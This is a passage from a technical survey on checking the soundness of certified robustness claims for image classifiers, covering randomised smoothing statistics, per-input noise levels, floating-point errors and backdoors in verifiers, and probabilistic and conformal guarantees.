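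These savings apply to a yes-or-no question at one radius. Estimating p_A precisely still takes many votes. The betting sequence needed about 200,000 per image to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01, compared with about 769,000 for the earlier method. If a certifier stops as soon as it has proved robustness at radius 0.5, its votes provide little information about larger radii, so its results support a certified accuracy at 0.5 but not a full curve or an ACR.

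Sample sizes that vary between images are a warning sign, as are remarks that the certifier drew extra votes in "borderline" cases. Either is acceptable if the paper explains how it divided α among its successive checks of the votes or names the confidence sequence it used.

### Estimates and learned predictors in place of a bound

A simpler error is to put the observed share of votes into the radius formula instead of a lower bound. The difference is small for most images with 100,000 votes but large with 100. If 99 of 100 votes go to class A at σ = 0.5, the plain estimate gives a radius of 1.16, while the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 gives 0.67. If all 100 go to A, the plain estimate gives an infinite radius. A certified-accuracy curve that continues past the cap for its n and α is therefore a strong sign that it was not computed from a valid bound of the standard kind.

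Learned predictors are harder to spot because the bound still appears in the algorithm. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate network to predict each class's share of the noisy votes from a clean image. To make the training data, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each training image, which took 180 to 190 hours. For a new image, they check the predicted class with about 100 real votes, multiply the surrogate's predicted share by 100,000, and pass the result to the Clopper–Pearson function as if it were a count. This takes 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, compared with about 11.5 seconds for real sampling.

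α no longer bounds the probability that the certificate is wrong, even though the output looks like an ordinary one. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires a count from independent runs of the base classifier, and nobody has carried out those runs. For a predicted share of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, multiplying by a million instead of 100,000 raises the radius from 1.145 to 1.157 without any new evidence about the image.

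Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the errors by comparing the predicted radii with radii from real sampling on CIFAR-10. The surrogates were ResNets with 20, 56 or 110 layers.

| σ | Surrogate | Radius too large (share of test set) | Average excess | Radius too small (share of test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ResNet-20 | 20.8% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.25 | ResNet-56 | 19.2% | 29.3% | 35.4% |
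| 0.25 | ResNet-110 | 18.7% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| 0.50 | ResNet-20 | 22.9% | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.50 | ResNet-56 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| 0.50 | ResNet-110 | 20.0% | 27.1% | 30.1% |

The comparison included only images for which both radii exceeded 0.25, roughly half of the test set. The surrogates overestimated the radius for 34% to 46% of these images, or about a fifth of the test set, typically by around 30%.

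Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a sampled radius is an underestimate, so a larger predicted radius may still be below the one the theorem would give for the exact p_A. This is true but explains little of the excess. At σ = 0.5, the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 0.77. With 100,000 votes, sampling uncertainty lowers a radius of that size by about 0.01, but the predictions exceeded the sampled radii by an average of between 0.16 and 0.21. Some of the predicted radii may still be correct for the smoothed classifier, just as a certificate can be true even when the bound behind it fails, but the procedure does not prove that they are.

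The errors partly cancel in the summary figures, which makes the problem hard to see. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the ResNet-20 surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 22.1%, and real sampling gave 21.9%. A close match between two curves is therefore poor evidence that the individual radii are sound. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates need a stronger mathematical basis.

A surrogate can still save time without weakening the guarantee. It could pick the images worth certifying, or suggest how many votes to draw for each. Its errors would waste computation or lose certificates, but every bound would still be computed from fresh votes.

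### A separate σ for each input

An image far from the boundary between classes can tolerate more noise than one close to it, so the σ that gives the largest radius varies between images. Choosing σ this way for each test image does not produce a valid certificate, because an adversary who alters the image may also alter the choice of σ. Fixing σ at the value chosen for the original image would solve this, but a deployed system receives only the altered image and can't determine that value.

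*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how little the noise level can vary from one input to another. When it differs between the original and perturbed images, the worst-case base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. In high dimensions, such a classifier can greatly weaken the certificate.

The usual radius formula can fail when σ varies between images, because the length of the noise varies with it. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 27.7 and rarely strays from this by more than 1. At σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. A base classifier could therefore return class A whenever the noise is long and class B whenever it is short. It would give A almost every vote at an image that uses σ = 0.5 and B almost every vote at a neighbour that uses σ = 0.45, however close the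 two images are. The formula would report a large radius for the first image, even though the true radius might be practically zero.

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible at any distance. The table gives the lowest permitted ratio of the neighbour's σ to the original's.

| Data set | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
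| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

A CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.55 if σ is constant. If σ varies between images, the image can't have a certified radius of 1.0 when any image within that distance uses a σ below about 0.477. In practice the two σ values must be even closer, because this limit ignores the distance between the images.

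Súkeník and colleagues conclude that three earlier papers, which optimised σ separately for each test image, reported invalid certificates. One of the research groups later recognised the problem and changed its method.

To fix this, Súkeník and colleagues propose letting σ vary so slowly that the certifier can allow for the worst case. They limit how much the logarithm of σ can change per unit of distance. At a limit of 0.01, σ can change by only about 1% between images that are 1.0 apart. The certifier then finds the largest radius at which the predicted class would stay the same under both the highest and the lowest σ that the limit permits. They set σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, with more noise for isolated images.

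On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method did slightly better than a constant σ at low noise levels such as 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by making the curve's drop at the cap less sudden, but generally did worse at 0.50. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

Other repairs divide the input space into regions and keep σ constant within each one. A certificate is then valid if it stays within its region. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), however, earlier schemes of this kind made the classifier depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An evaluator can test for this by rerunning the certification on a shuffled test set. If predictions change by more than random sampling would explain, the reported score is specific to the order in which the images were processed.

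The dual method of Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, avoids this dependence by certifying the choice of σ. The strict limits in the table also do not apply to it, because σ is constant throughout the certified region and can change freely outside it.

If a paper chooses σ per image, the reader should check how it sets σ for neighbouring images. A valid certificate needs a proof either that σ is constant throughout the certified region or that the radius accounts for changes in σ. If the method section describes only a search for the best σ at each test image, the radii are unproven for the deployed system.

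## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

A certificate can be false because of rounding, even if its theorem is correct and its statistics are sound. The proofs behind all three families of certifier assume exact real-number arithmetic. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in the 64-bit format and 7 in the 32-bit), so they round after each operation. This rounding can affect both the certifier's calculation and the network's scores.

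### A false smoothing certificate

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a simple base classifier that breaks the smoothing certificate. Its input is one number, such as the brightness of a pixel. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input and then adds 210/255 back. It returns class 1 if the result equals the original input and class 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic, it would always return class 1.

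Suppose a computer keeps only three significant decimal digits and stores 210/255 as 0.824. If the input is 0.824 and the noise is −0.778, the noisy input is 0.046. Subtracting 0.824 and adding it back gives 0.046 again, so the classifier returns class 1. If the input is instead 0 and the noise is 0.0456, the noisy input is 0.0456. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.7784, which the computer rounds to −0.778, and adding 0.824 back gives 0.046 instead of 0.0456, so the classifier returns class 0. The classifier can therefore often tell whether a noisy input could have come from 210/255.

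Voráček and Hein ran this classifier with σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. At 210/255, almost every noisy copy received class 1. A simple bound on the vote share gave a certified radius of 1.26, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9. At 0, which is 0.82 away, class 1 received 46% of the votes, so the smoothed prediction is class 0. By the theorem, class 1 should have received at least 81% of the votes there. With 100,000 samples, chance cannot explain the difference.

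The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs. Votes at one image are evidence about a neighbour because the same noisy image could have come from either. Rounding removes some of this overlap at each pixel value, and the fractions that remain multiply across the image. At σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found that for any brightness of at least 5/255, some other brightness within 2/255 of it could have produced less than 99% of the same noisy values. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are that bright, the probability that an entire noisy copy could also have come from the worst neighbour is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

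They used this to fake certificates for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, after merging the ten classes into two. Their base classifier applies the subtract-and-add check to every pixel value, using each stored test image in turn. If a noisy input passes the check for a stored image, the classifier returns that image's label. Otherwise, it chooses the class by whether the first pixel value is above 127/255. Smoothing with σ = 1 certifies all 1,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The adversary changes the first value by 240/255 and all the others by 1/255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.97. Some of the resulting inputs have pixel values outside the legal range, but the certificate is supposed to cover those too.

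Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network. The system would use the fake classifier near the images of a leaked test set and the ordinary network everywhere else. The fake classifier needs only linear layers and ReLUs, so an inspector could not recognise it by its type of architecture.

They found no sign of this problem in ordinary classifiers. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks, they compared standard smoothing with a version that accounts for rounding, using 500 test images. The certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 points, or two images, at every noise level and radius. In another set, the largest difference was one point, in favor of the version that accounts for rounding. The published smoothing results in earlier sections are therefore probably close to what a sound program would give, although similar scores don't rule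 out false certificates for individual images.

### Sampling the rounded noise directly

The repair by Voráček and Hein first rounds every noisy pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before it reaches the network. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also covers the rounding step and the network treated as one classifier. Adding floating-point noise and then rounding would not be enough, because generating the noise also introduces rounding errors.

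Their program instead draws the rounded value directly. For a given original value, each multiple of 1/255 has a probability equal to the area under the Gaussian curve within half a step of it. The program computes the boundaries between these areas once, with as many digits as it needs. It then draws a random 64-bit integer for each pixel and looks up which area the integer falls in. If an integer falls exactly on a boundary, the program counts that noisy copy as a vote against the class it is certifying. The chance that this happens even once in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image is below 4 in a million.

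Drawing new noise for each CIFAR-10 image raises the certification time from 9.82 to 31.70 seconds. Using the same 100,000 noise patterns for every image brings it back to 9.87 seconds. Each certificate remains valid, but the failures are no longer independent across images. Cohen and colleagues' formula for correcting certified accuracy for failed bounds therefore no longer applies, but a union bound still does.

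The method is designed for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as stored images. For other inputs, the certifier can move x to the nearest point on a grid, certify that point, and subtract the distance moved from the radius. With a grid spacing of 1/1000 and 3,072 values, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, twice what its own formula yields.)

Using only integer arithmetic does not guarantee safety either. Voráček and Hein could not confirm the proof behind a 2021 integer-only method by Lin and co-authors, because the proof assumes that different probabilities always give different thresholds. With discrete noise, many probabilities give the same threshold.

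### Adversarial examples just inside the radius

Rounding can also make a computed radius slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) tests this first on linear classifiers, for which a short formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then searches thousands of nearby floating-point changes for one that alters the class without exceeding that radius.

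The length of the change is also computed, so it may be wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore used two tests of success. A change passes the weak test if its length, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. It passes the strong test if a guaranteed upper bound on its length is within the radius. Only passing the strong test proves that the certificate is false, because a change that passes the weak test may actually be slightly longer than the radius.

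| Target | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | not tested |

For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues reversed the procedure. They took steps of 0.00001 towards the decision boundary until the prediction changed, then ran the verifier on a region whose radius was the computed length of that change. A sound verifier should not certify this region, because it contains a counterexample. β-CROWN, a component of the contest winner α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such regions, and the mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671. Each radius was chosen to fall exactly where the prediction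 changes, so these figures are not error rates for a normal evaluation. At a fixed ε, few test images have a decision boundary almost exactly that far away.

Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing on MNIST, but this result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They point out that the attack appears to accept a simple majority of votes on noisy inputs as proof that the class has changed, and that it tries many candidates without allowing for some succeeding by chance.

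No single constant can be subtracted from every model's radii to make them safe, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. On one MNIST image, the error was only in the 13th decimal place. But Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000, and they found adversarial examples even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. The radius in that example is above 10^16, so the relative error is tiny and the example is weak evidence about image classifiers.

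Their own remedy is interval arithmetic, as in interval bound propagation, but with outward rounding. The program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after every operation, then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to 0% under both tests. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in networks with small Lipschitz bounds to stay small and to be easy to track in the same way.

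### Rounding in complete verifiers

A complete verifier certifies inputs up to the limit of robustness, so even a small numerical error can make its answer wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on a mixed-integer solver. They ran one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, each with five implementations of the same convolution available through PyTorch.

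For each image, they reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched the certified region for the input with the smallest margin and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 at a time until rounding in the running network changed the class. They tested 32 images on each of two networks, using five versions of the calculation, and the attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked in 32 of the 64 cases that used a version based on Winograd's algorithm, which is faster but less accurate.

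The failures were on dimmed images, not the original test images, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false. The experiment also suggests that looseness gives a verifier some protection, since CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN by designing a network with one unit so close to its switching point that it stayed off in CROWN's calculation but could switch on in PyTorch's.

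They also reject verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. As with subtracting a constant from the radius, the extra margin may help for an ordinary network, but nothing proves it is large enough. Someone who controls the network can scale its scores so that a tiny rounding error becomes a large difference.

According to Szász and colleagues, the method in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, a 2021 paper by Zombori and co-authors, inserts a backdoor that exploits numerical errors inside the verifier's solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it fooled MIPVerify, RefinePoly and MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB to compute the VRAs in CTBench. They trained the networks themselves, so there is no reason to suspect a backdoor, but an evaluator who receives a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume it has none.

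### When deployment changes the calculation

A deployed network can also differ from the one the verifier checked, because computers can add the same numbers in different orders and get different results. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds the 1 away, but gives 1 if it subtracts first. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

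Szász and colleagues built backdoors from such sums and added them to an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.11% whenever a backdoor was active. One backdoor responds to the precision of the arithmetic and three respond to the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one of the backdoored networks kept its full accuracy on batches of ten images but fell to 0.11% when it processed images one at a time.

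They then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. "Found" in the table means the verifier certified none of the images, which is the correct result. Order 1 is the easiest order-based backdoor for a verifier to find and Order 3 is the hardest. The last column gives the results for Zombori and co-authors' attack.

| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Solver attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
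| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found (64-bit runs) |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Solver error |

Every verifier missed the precision backdoor. This is the most worrying result because verifying a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploying it in 32-bit is enough to activate the backdoor. The failures on Order 3 are a less immediate concern, since none of the eight deployment settings that Szász and colleagues tried activated it. They argue that a sound verifier should still find it, because few evaluators can list every order that a complex system might use.

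Jia and Rinard do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they suggest restricting weights and activations to coarsely spaced values so that the program can round away any numerical error after each calculation. Interval bounds would also cover the deployed network if its order of operations were fixed and the verifier used the same order, precision and rounding rules, so a guarantee about that network has to specify all three.

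### Random numbers and stateless models

Smoothing also assumes that the votes come from independent draws of the stated noise, but computers normally use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed algorithm computes from a starting seed. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical statistical test can distinguish from true randomness. Their rounding repair still depends on the generator, because it assumes that the random integers behave like fair coin tosses.

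*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) notes that practitioners rarely check how close their noise is to a Gaussian. It presents two attacks on smoothing by an adversary who can tamper with the random number generator. The first replaces Gaussian noise with another distribution, such as Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The second is harder to notice because it changes only one bit in every 64 inside the generator. In both cases the certifier still applies the Gaussian formula to votes that no longer come from Gaussian noise.

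The base model must also treat each noisy copy independently of earlier inputs and outputs. Voráček and Hein describe a model that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. At 100,100 calls per image, CERTIFY would give the first nine images large certified radii for class 0, although the model ignores its input and would later return class 1 for the same images.

This can happen by accident with batch normalisation, a layer in many networks that rescales values using averages. In training mode, the layer computes those averages from the current batch, so the vote for one noisy copy depends on the other copies processed with it. An evaluator should switch the network to evaluation mode, which uses fixed averages. A base model may make random choices of its own, but it must make them independently for each copy.

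### Tests to run before trusting a certificate

A verifier should first be tested on networks with known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides 26 models with 206 planted counterexamples. Quick attacks usually miss them, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. In the version used for the 2025 contest, every instance has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any "verified" answer as a likely bug. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version, which adds a residual network. Passing these tests makes common programming errors less likely but doesn't establish that the verifier handles rounding correctly.

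The remaining tests use the evaluator's own model and software.

1. **Certify up to a known counterexample.** Find an adversarial example, compute a guaranteed upper bound on its distance from the original, and ask the verifier to certify that distance. Any certificate is false.

2. **Attack the certified inputs on the deployed system.** Use the same hardware, library, precision and batch size as in deployment, and start from the inputs with the smallest margins. Jia and Rinard's search succeeded from a margin as large as 0.00032, so an attack should not stop at margins near the last stored digit.

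3. **Change the numerical settings.** Run the same images in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, one at a time and in batches, and on every type of processor that the system will use. A changed prediction on a certified input needs an explanation. This test would have exposed the precision backdoor but not Order 3.

4. **Put the subtract-and-add classifier through the smoothing code.** Use the same precision throughout, or the effect may disappear. If the code certifies 210/255 beyond a radius of 0.82 and predicts a different class at 0, it does not handle rounding soundly. The repaired procedure of Voráček and Hein certifies only 0.6.

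5. **Check the noise and the model's memory.** Save a set of noisy copies and classify them alone, in batches, and in a different order. For a deterministic base model, each copy should get the same class every time. Compare a large sample of the noise with the intended distribution, and record the generator and seed. A statistical test can reveal the wrong distribution but may miss a subtle change to the generator, so the evaluator should also control where the random numbers come from.

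## Telling apart three kinds of probabilistic guarantee

Readers can misunderstand a guarantee even when its statistics and arithmetic are sound. "Robust with probability 99.9%" can mean three things, depending on what the probability ranges over. An adversary can do far more under some of these meanings than others.

### What varies at random

In randomised smoothing, only the certifier's noise is random. For a fixed input x,

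P(CERTIFY returns class A and radius R, but g(x + δ) ≠ A for some ‖δ‖₂ < R) ≤ α,

where the probability is over the noisy copies. This is a sampling guarantee. The words "for some" are inside the probability, so a certificate covers every perturbation within the radius at once. If α = 0.001, an adversary who has to choose the input before the certifier draws its noise cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above 0.1%.

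A perturbation guarantee limits the share of perturbations that do harm:

P(F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)) ≤ ρ,

where δ is random, for example uniform over the permitted region. An adversary does not choose δ at random. If even one harmful perturbation exists, the adversary is free to use it, however small ρ is.

In a marginal guarantee, the input itself is random:

P(for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the system accepts x + δ although F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)) ≤ η,

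where x comes from the data the system will meet in use. The adversary may pick the worst δ for every input and will still succeed on at most a share η of them, on average. But no particular input has any protection. An adversary who can also choose which inputs to attack may find that all of the chosen ones belong to that share.

The type of guarantee depends on whether repeating the evaluation would mean resampling the certifier's noise, the perturbation or the input.

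### Why random perturbations miss what an adversary finds

If an image of 3,072 values lies one tenth of the permitted ℓ2 radius from a classifier's flat decision boundary, an adversary can reach the boundary with a tenth of the permitted change by moving straight towards it. A random perturbation drawn uniformly from the permitted ball almost never goes far enough in that direction. Its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√3074 of the radius, or 1.8%, so the boundary is about 5.5 standard deviations away. Only about 1.4 in 100 million such perturbations cross it, and a million random samples would include none of them with probability 98.6%.

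Smoothing detects the nearby boundary with fewer samples. If the ball has a radius of 1.0 and σ = 0.5, the noise pushes 42% of the noisy copies across the boundary, and with 100,000 votes CERTIFY returns a radius of about 0.09, close to the true distance of 0.1. This works because the smoothing theorem converts the vote share into a claim about every small perturbation, while no such theorem applies to uniform samples from inside the ball.

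They do support a bound on the harmful share. If n independent random perturbations all leave the prediction unchanged, then with confidence 1 − α,

ρ ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), which is roughly ln(1/α)/n.

If all n samples are clean, the upper bound on the share of harmful perturbations is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. A million clean samples thus give 95% confidence that at most 3 perturbations in a million are harmful. Lowering the bound to the true share in the example, at 99.9% confidence, would take about 500 million clean samples, and the adversarial example would still exist.

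### Statistical verification

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed the harmful share as a measure of robustness. The harmful share indicates how common counterexamples are, whereas a conventional verifier that finds one reports only that it exists.

The share is often too small for plain sampling, so they estimate it with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. The program draws 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the tenth with the smallest margins, whose largest margin becomes the cut-off. It copies these back up to 10,000, then moves each copy through up to a thousand small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise the margin above the cut-off. The program repeats these steps, lowering the cut-off each time, until it reaches zero, where the prediction changes. Each round contributes a factor of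 about one tenth, so a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes eight rounds.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly found no violations for the other 328.

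The program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a preset cut-off, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one MNIST experiment, so a zero does not prove that there are no counterexamples. Because the moved copies are not independent draws, the estimate lacks the confidence level that the clean-sample bound has. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Counterexamples can also lie in a region that has zero probability under random sampling.

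They justify the measure with applications where disturbances arise by chance rather than from an adversary. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and may be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether its failure rate under ordinary sensor noise is acceptable. A probability is more useful for that decision than knowing that a counterexample exists.

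### Probabilistic robustness as a benchmark score

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the idea into a score for a whole test set:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test inputs for which P(F(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here y is the true label, so ProbAcc(0.01) is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. Showing with 95% confidence that a single image meets this 99% threshold takes at least 299 sampled perturbations, all classified correctly.

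They also proposed a training method that focuses on the worst few per cent of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55%, compared with 82.32% for PGD training. But the resulting network had almost no resistance to an adversary. Its accuracy under a PGD attack of the same size was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for PGD training.

Robey and colleagues present the small loss of accuracy from this kind of robustness as an advantage. For two classes with Gaussian distributions, they prove that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any ρ above zero. The loss does not vanish with ρ = 0, which requires robustness to every perturbation. For ρ above zero, the loss is small because the requirement barely constrains the classifier. In the earlier example, with 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary needs to be only about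 4% of the ball's radius away for 99% of uniform perturbations to be harmless.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering 229 models on seven data sets. The table shows four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations are uniform and change each pixel value by at most 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. AT-PR is adversarial training adapted to random perturbations. The last column is the published ProbAcc multiplied by the accuracy, so that misclassified images count as failures.

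| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correctly classified images | ProbAcc(0.01), all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and that there may be little practical need for separate methods. This conclusion depends on measuring probabilistic robustness only over correctly classified images, where PGD training beats training on uniform noise by about 3 points. Over all images, PGD training trails training on uniform noise by about 7 points and is also behind standard training.

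They exclude misclassified images because a stable wrong answer is not robustness, and they think the code of Robey and colleagues probably includes these images by mistake. But Robey and colleagues' definition requires the model to predict the true label, so a stable wrong answer already counts as a failure, as it does in VRA.

Adversarial training looks better at larger perturbations, though another method can match it. At a limit of 0.12, the average chance of a correct answer over all images is about 80% for both PGD training and training on Gaussian noise, compared with 66% for training on uniform noise. Adversarial training's clear advantage is resistance to attack.

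The choice of noise can change the score as much as the choice of model. At a nominal size of 0.12, the network trained on uniform noise withstood 70% of uniform perturbations but only 49% of Gaussian ones. To predict failures in use, an evaluator therefore has to measure or model the real noise, and should report its distribution with the score.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on the share of harmless perturbations. They write it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

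harmless share ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any misclassified input).

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half. By Markov's inequality, an average loss of 0.02 under noise therefore guarantees that at least 97% of perturbations do not cause a misclassification. Training can raise this bound by lowering the average loss, but an adversary can still use any harmful perturbations in the remaining 3%.

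### Conformal prediction and coverage under attack

Conformal prediction is the best-known source of marginal guarantees. It returns a set of classes instead of a single class, and the set contains the true class with a chosen probability 1 − η, called the coverage.

The method needs n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each, it computes a score that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. It sorts the scores in increasing order and sets the threshold τ to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − η), rounded up. For a new input, it returns every class whose score is at most τ. With 999 examples and η = 0.1, τ is the 900th smallest score. If τ = 0.7 and the model gives an image probabilities of 55% for cat, 35% for dog and 10% for fox, the method returns {cat, dog}.

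If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, whatever the model. This 90% is an average over inputs. On CIFAR-10, 90% coverage could mean always covering nine of the ten classes and never covering the tenth.

An attack invalidates the argument because the altered input no longer comes from the same source as the calibration examples. The adversary can raise the true label's score above τ, removing it from the set. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) notes that standard conformal prediction misses its target coverage on attacked data. The paper's method takes one quantile over random perturbations and another over the calibration examples. This combines a perturbation guarantee with a marginal one, so an adversary can still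 use the perturbations that the first quantile leaves out.

Covering every perturbation requires a limit on how far an attack can move the score. Gendler and co-authors obtained one from smoothing in their 2021 method, randomised smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). They average the score over Gaussian noise and apply Φ⁻¹ to the result. The transformed score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, so an attack of size ε can raise it by at most ε/σ. Adding ε/σ to the threshold should therefore restore the coverage:

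P(y is in the set returned for x′) ≥ 1 − η, for any x′ within ε of x.

### The flaw in RSCP and its repair

The limit of ε/σ applies to the exact average over all noise, but in practice RSCP averages over a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that RSCP never bounds the difference between the two averages, so its guarantee does not hold for the method as implemented. This is the same kind of error as putting an observed vote share into the smoothing formula without a confidence bound. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the problem the same way.

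The obvious repair would bound the sampling error on every calibration example at once, which is difficult. Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the finite average itself as the score. Conformal prediction permits random scores as long as the program computes them in the same way for calibration and test inputs. The error then matters only for the new example, once at the clean input and once at the attacked one. For N noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality limits each error to

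b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

except with probability β. The repaired method, RSCP+, accepts a class if its average score at the received input is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ) + b.

To allow for the two possible failures, it computes τ for a coverage of 1 − η + 2β instead of 1 − η.

The corrections can make the sets useless. Suppose τ = 0.84, ε/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. Without the corrections, the limit would be 0.93. With N = 1,000, b is 0.059 and the limit becomes 1.02. No score can exceed 1, so the method accepts every class for every image. The resulting set always contains the true label, so the guarantee is valid but gives no information. With N = 10,000, the limit is 0.96, so the method can exclude some classes.

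Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ alone returned every class on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so they added two ways to change the underlying score. One transforms it so that fewer scores lie just above the threshold, and raising the threshold therefore admits fewer extra classes. The other trains the model to produce small robust sets. These methods reduced set sizes by factors of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10 (to about 2.3 of 10 classes) and 16.9 on ImageNet (to about 59 of 1,000).

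Conformal prediction can also allow for an attack during calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes both a version that computes a worst-case bound for each new input and one that computes the bounds once, on the calibration examples, and adjusts the threshold accordingly. For both, an evaluator should report the average set size together with the coverage, since a method that always returns every class has perfect coverage.

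### Cheap certificates that are right on average

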